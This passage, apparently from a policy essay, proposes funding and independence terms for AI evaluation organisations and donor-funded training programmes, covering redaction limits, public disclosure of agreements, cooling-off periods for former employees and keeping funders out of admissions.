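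Thirty days should be enough to fix many security flaws, and the limit stops a company from postponing a report indefinitely. The narrow definition of what the company may redact is just as important. Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, the company could redact any non-public fact. Under these terms, it would have had to argue that each passage it wanted to redact contained a trade secret or could help someone do harm. It could probably still have removed a lot, so the evaluator should also keep METR's right to tell readers when a conclusion depends on missing evidence.

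Publishing the agreement online would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath, because contributors could have read about OpenAI's access before they wrote any problems. A company has little reason to hide the terms of a gift, though it may want to keep the price of a service confidential. If a company insists on keeping the funding itself secret, the evaluator should decline the money.

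The four-year rule would stop some of the best-qualified people from assessing their former employers. They could still assess other companies if they disclosed their history, or explain technical details to the team without helping to write its conclusions. A new evaluator with six staff may need to shorten the period to two years and disclose the exceptions.

A training programme can accept looser terms because it doesn't evaluate its donor's products, and employers can judge its graduates for themselves. It can take a direct grant, even one for a stated purpose, since paying for twenty student places doesn't change what the students learn. Losing a third of its income would be serious, but the programme could respond by admitting fewer people the next year. The company should have no say in admissions, or it could turn the programme into a free recruitment service or keep out people who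 want to work for regulators.

The programme should also publish where its graduates go. If most of them join the company that funds it, applicants and other donors may reasonably conclude that they are helping to pay for the company's recruitment.
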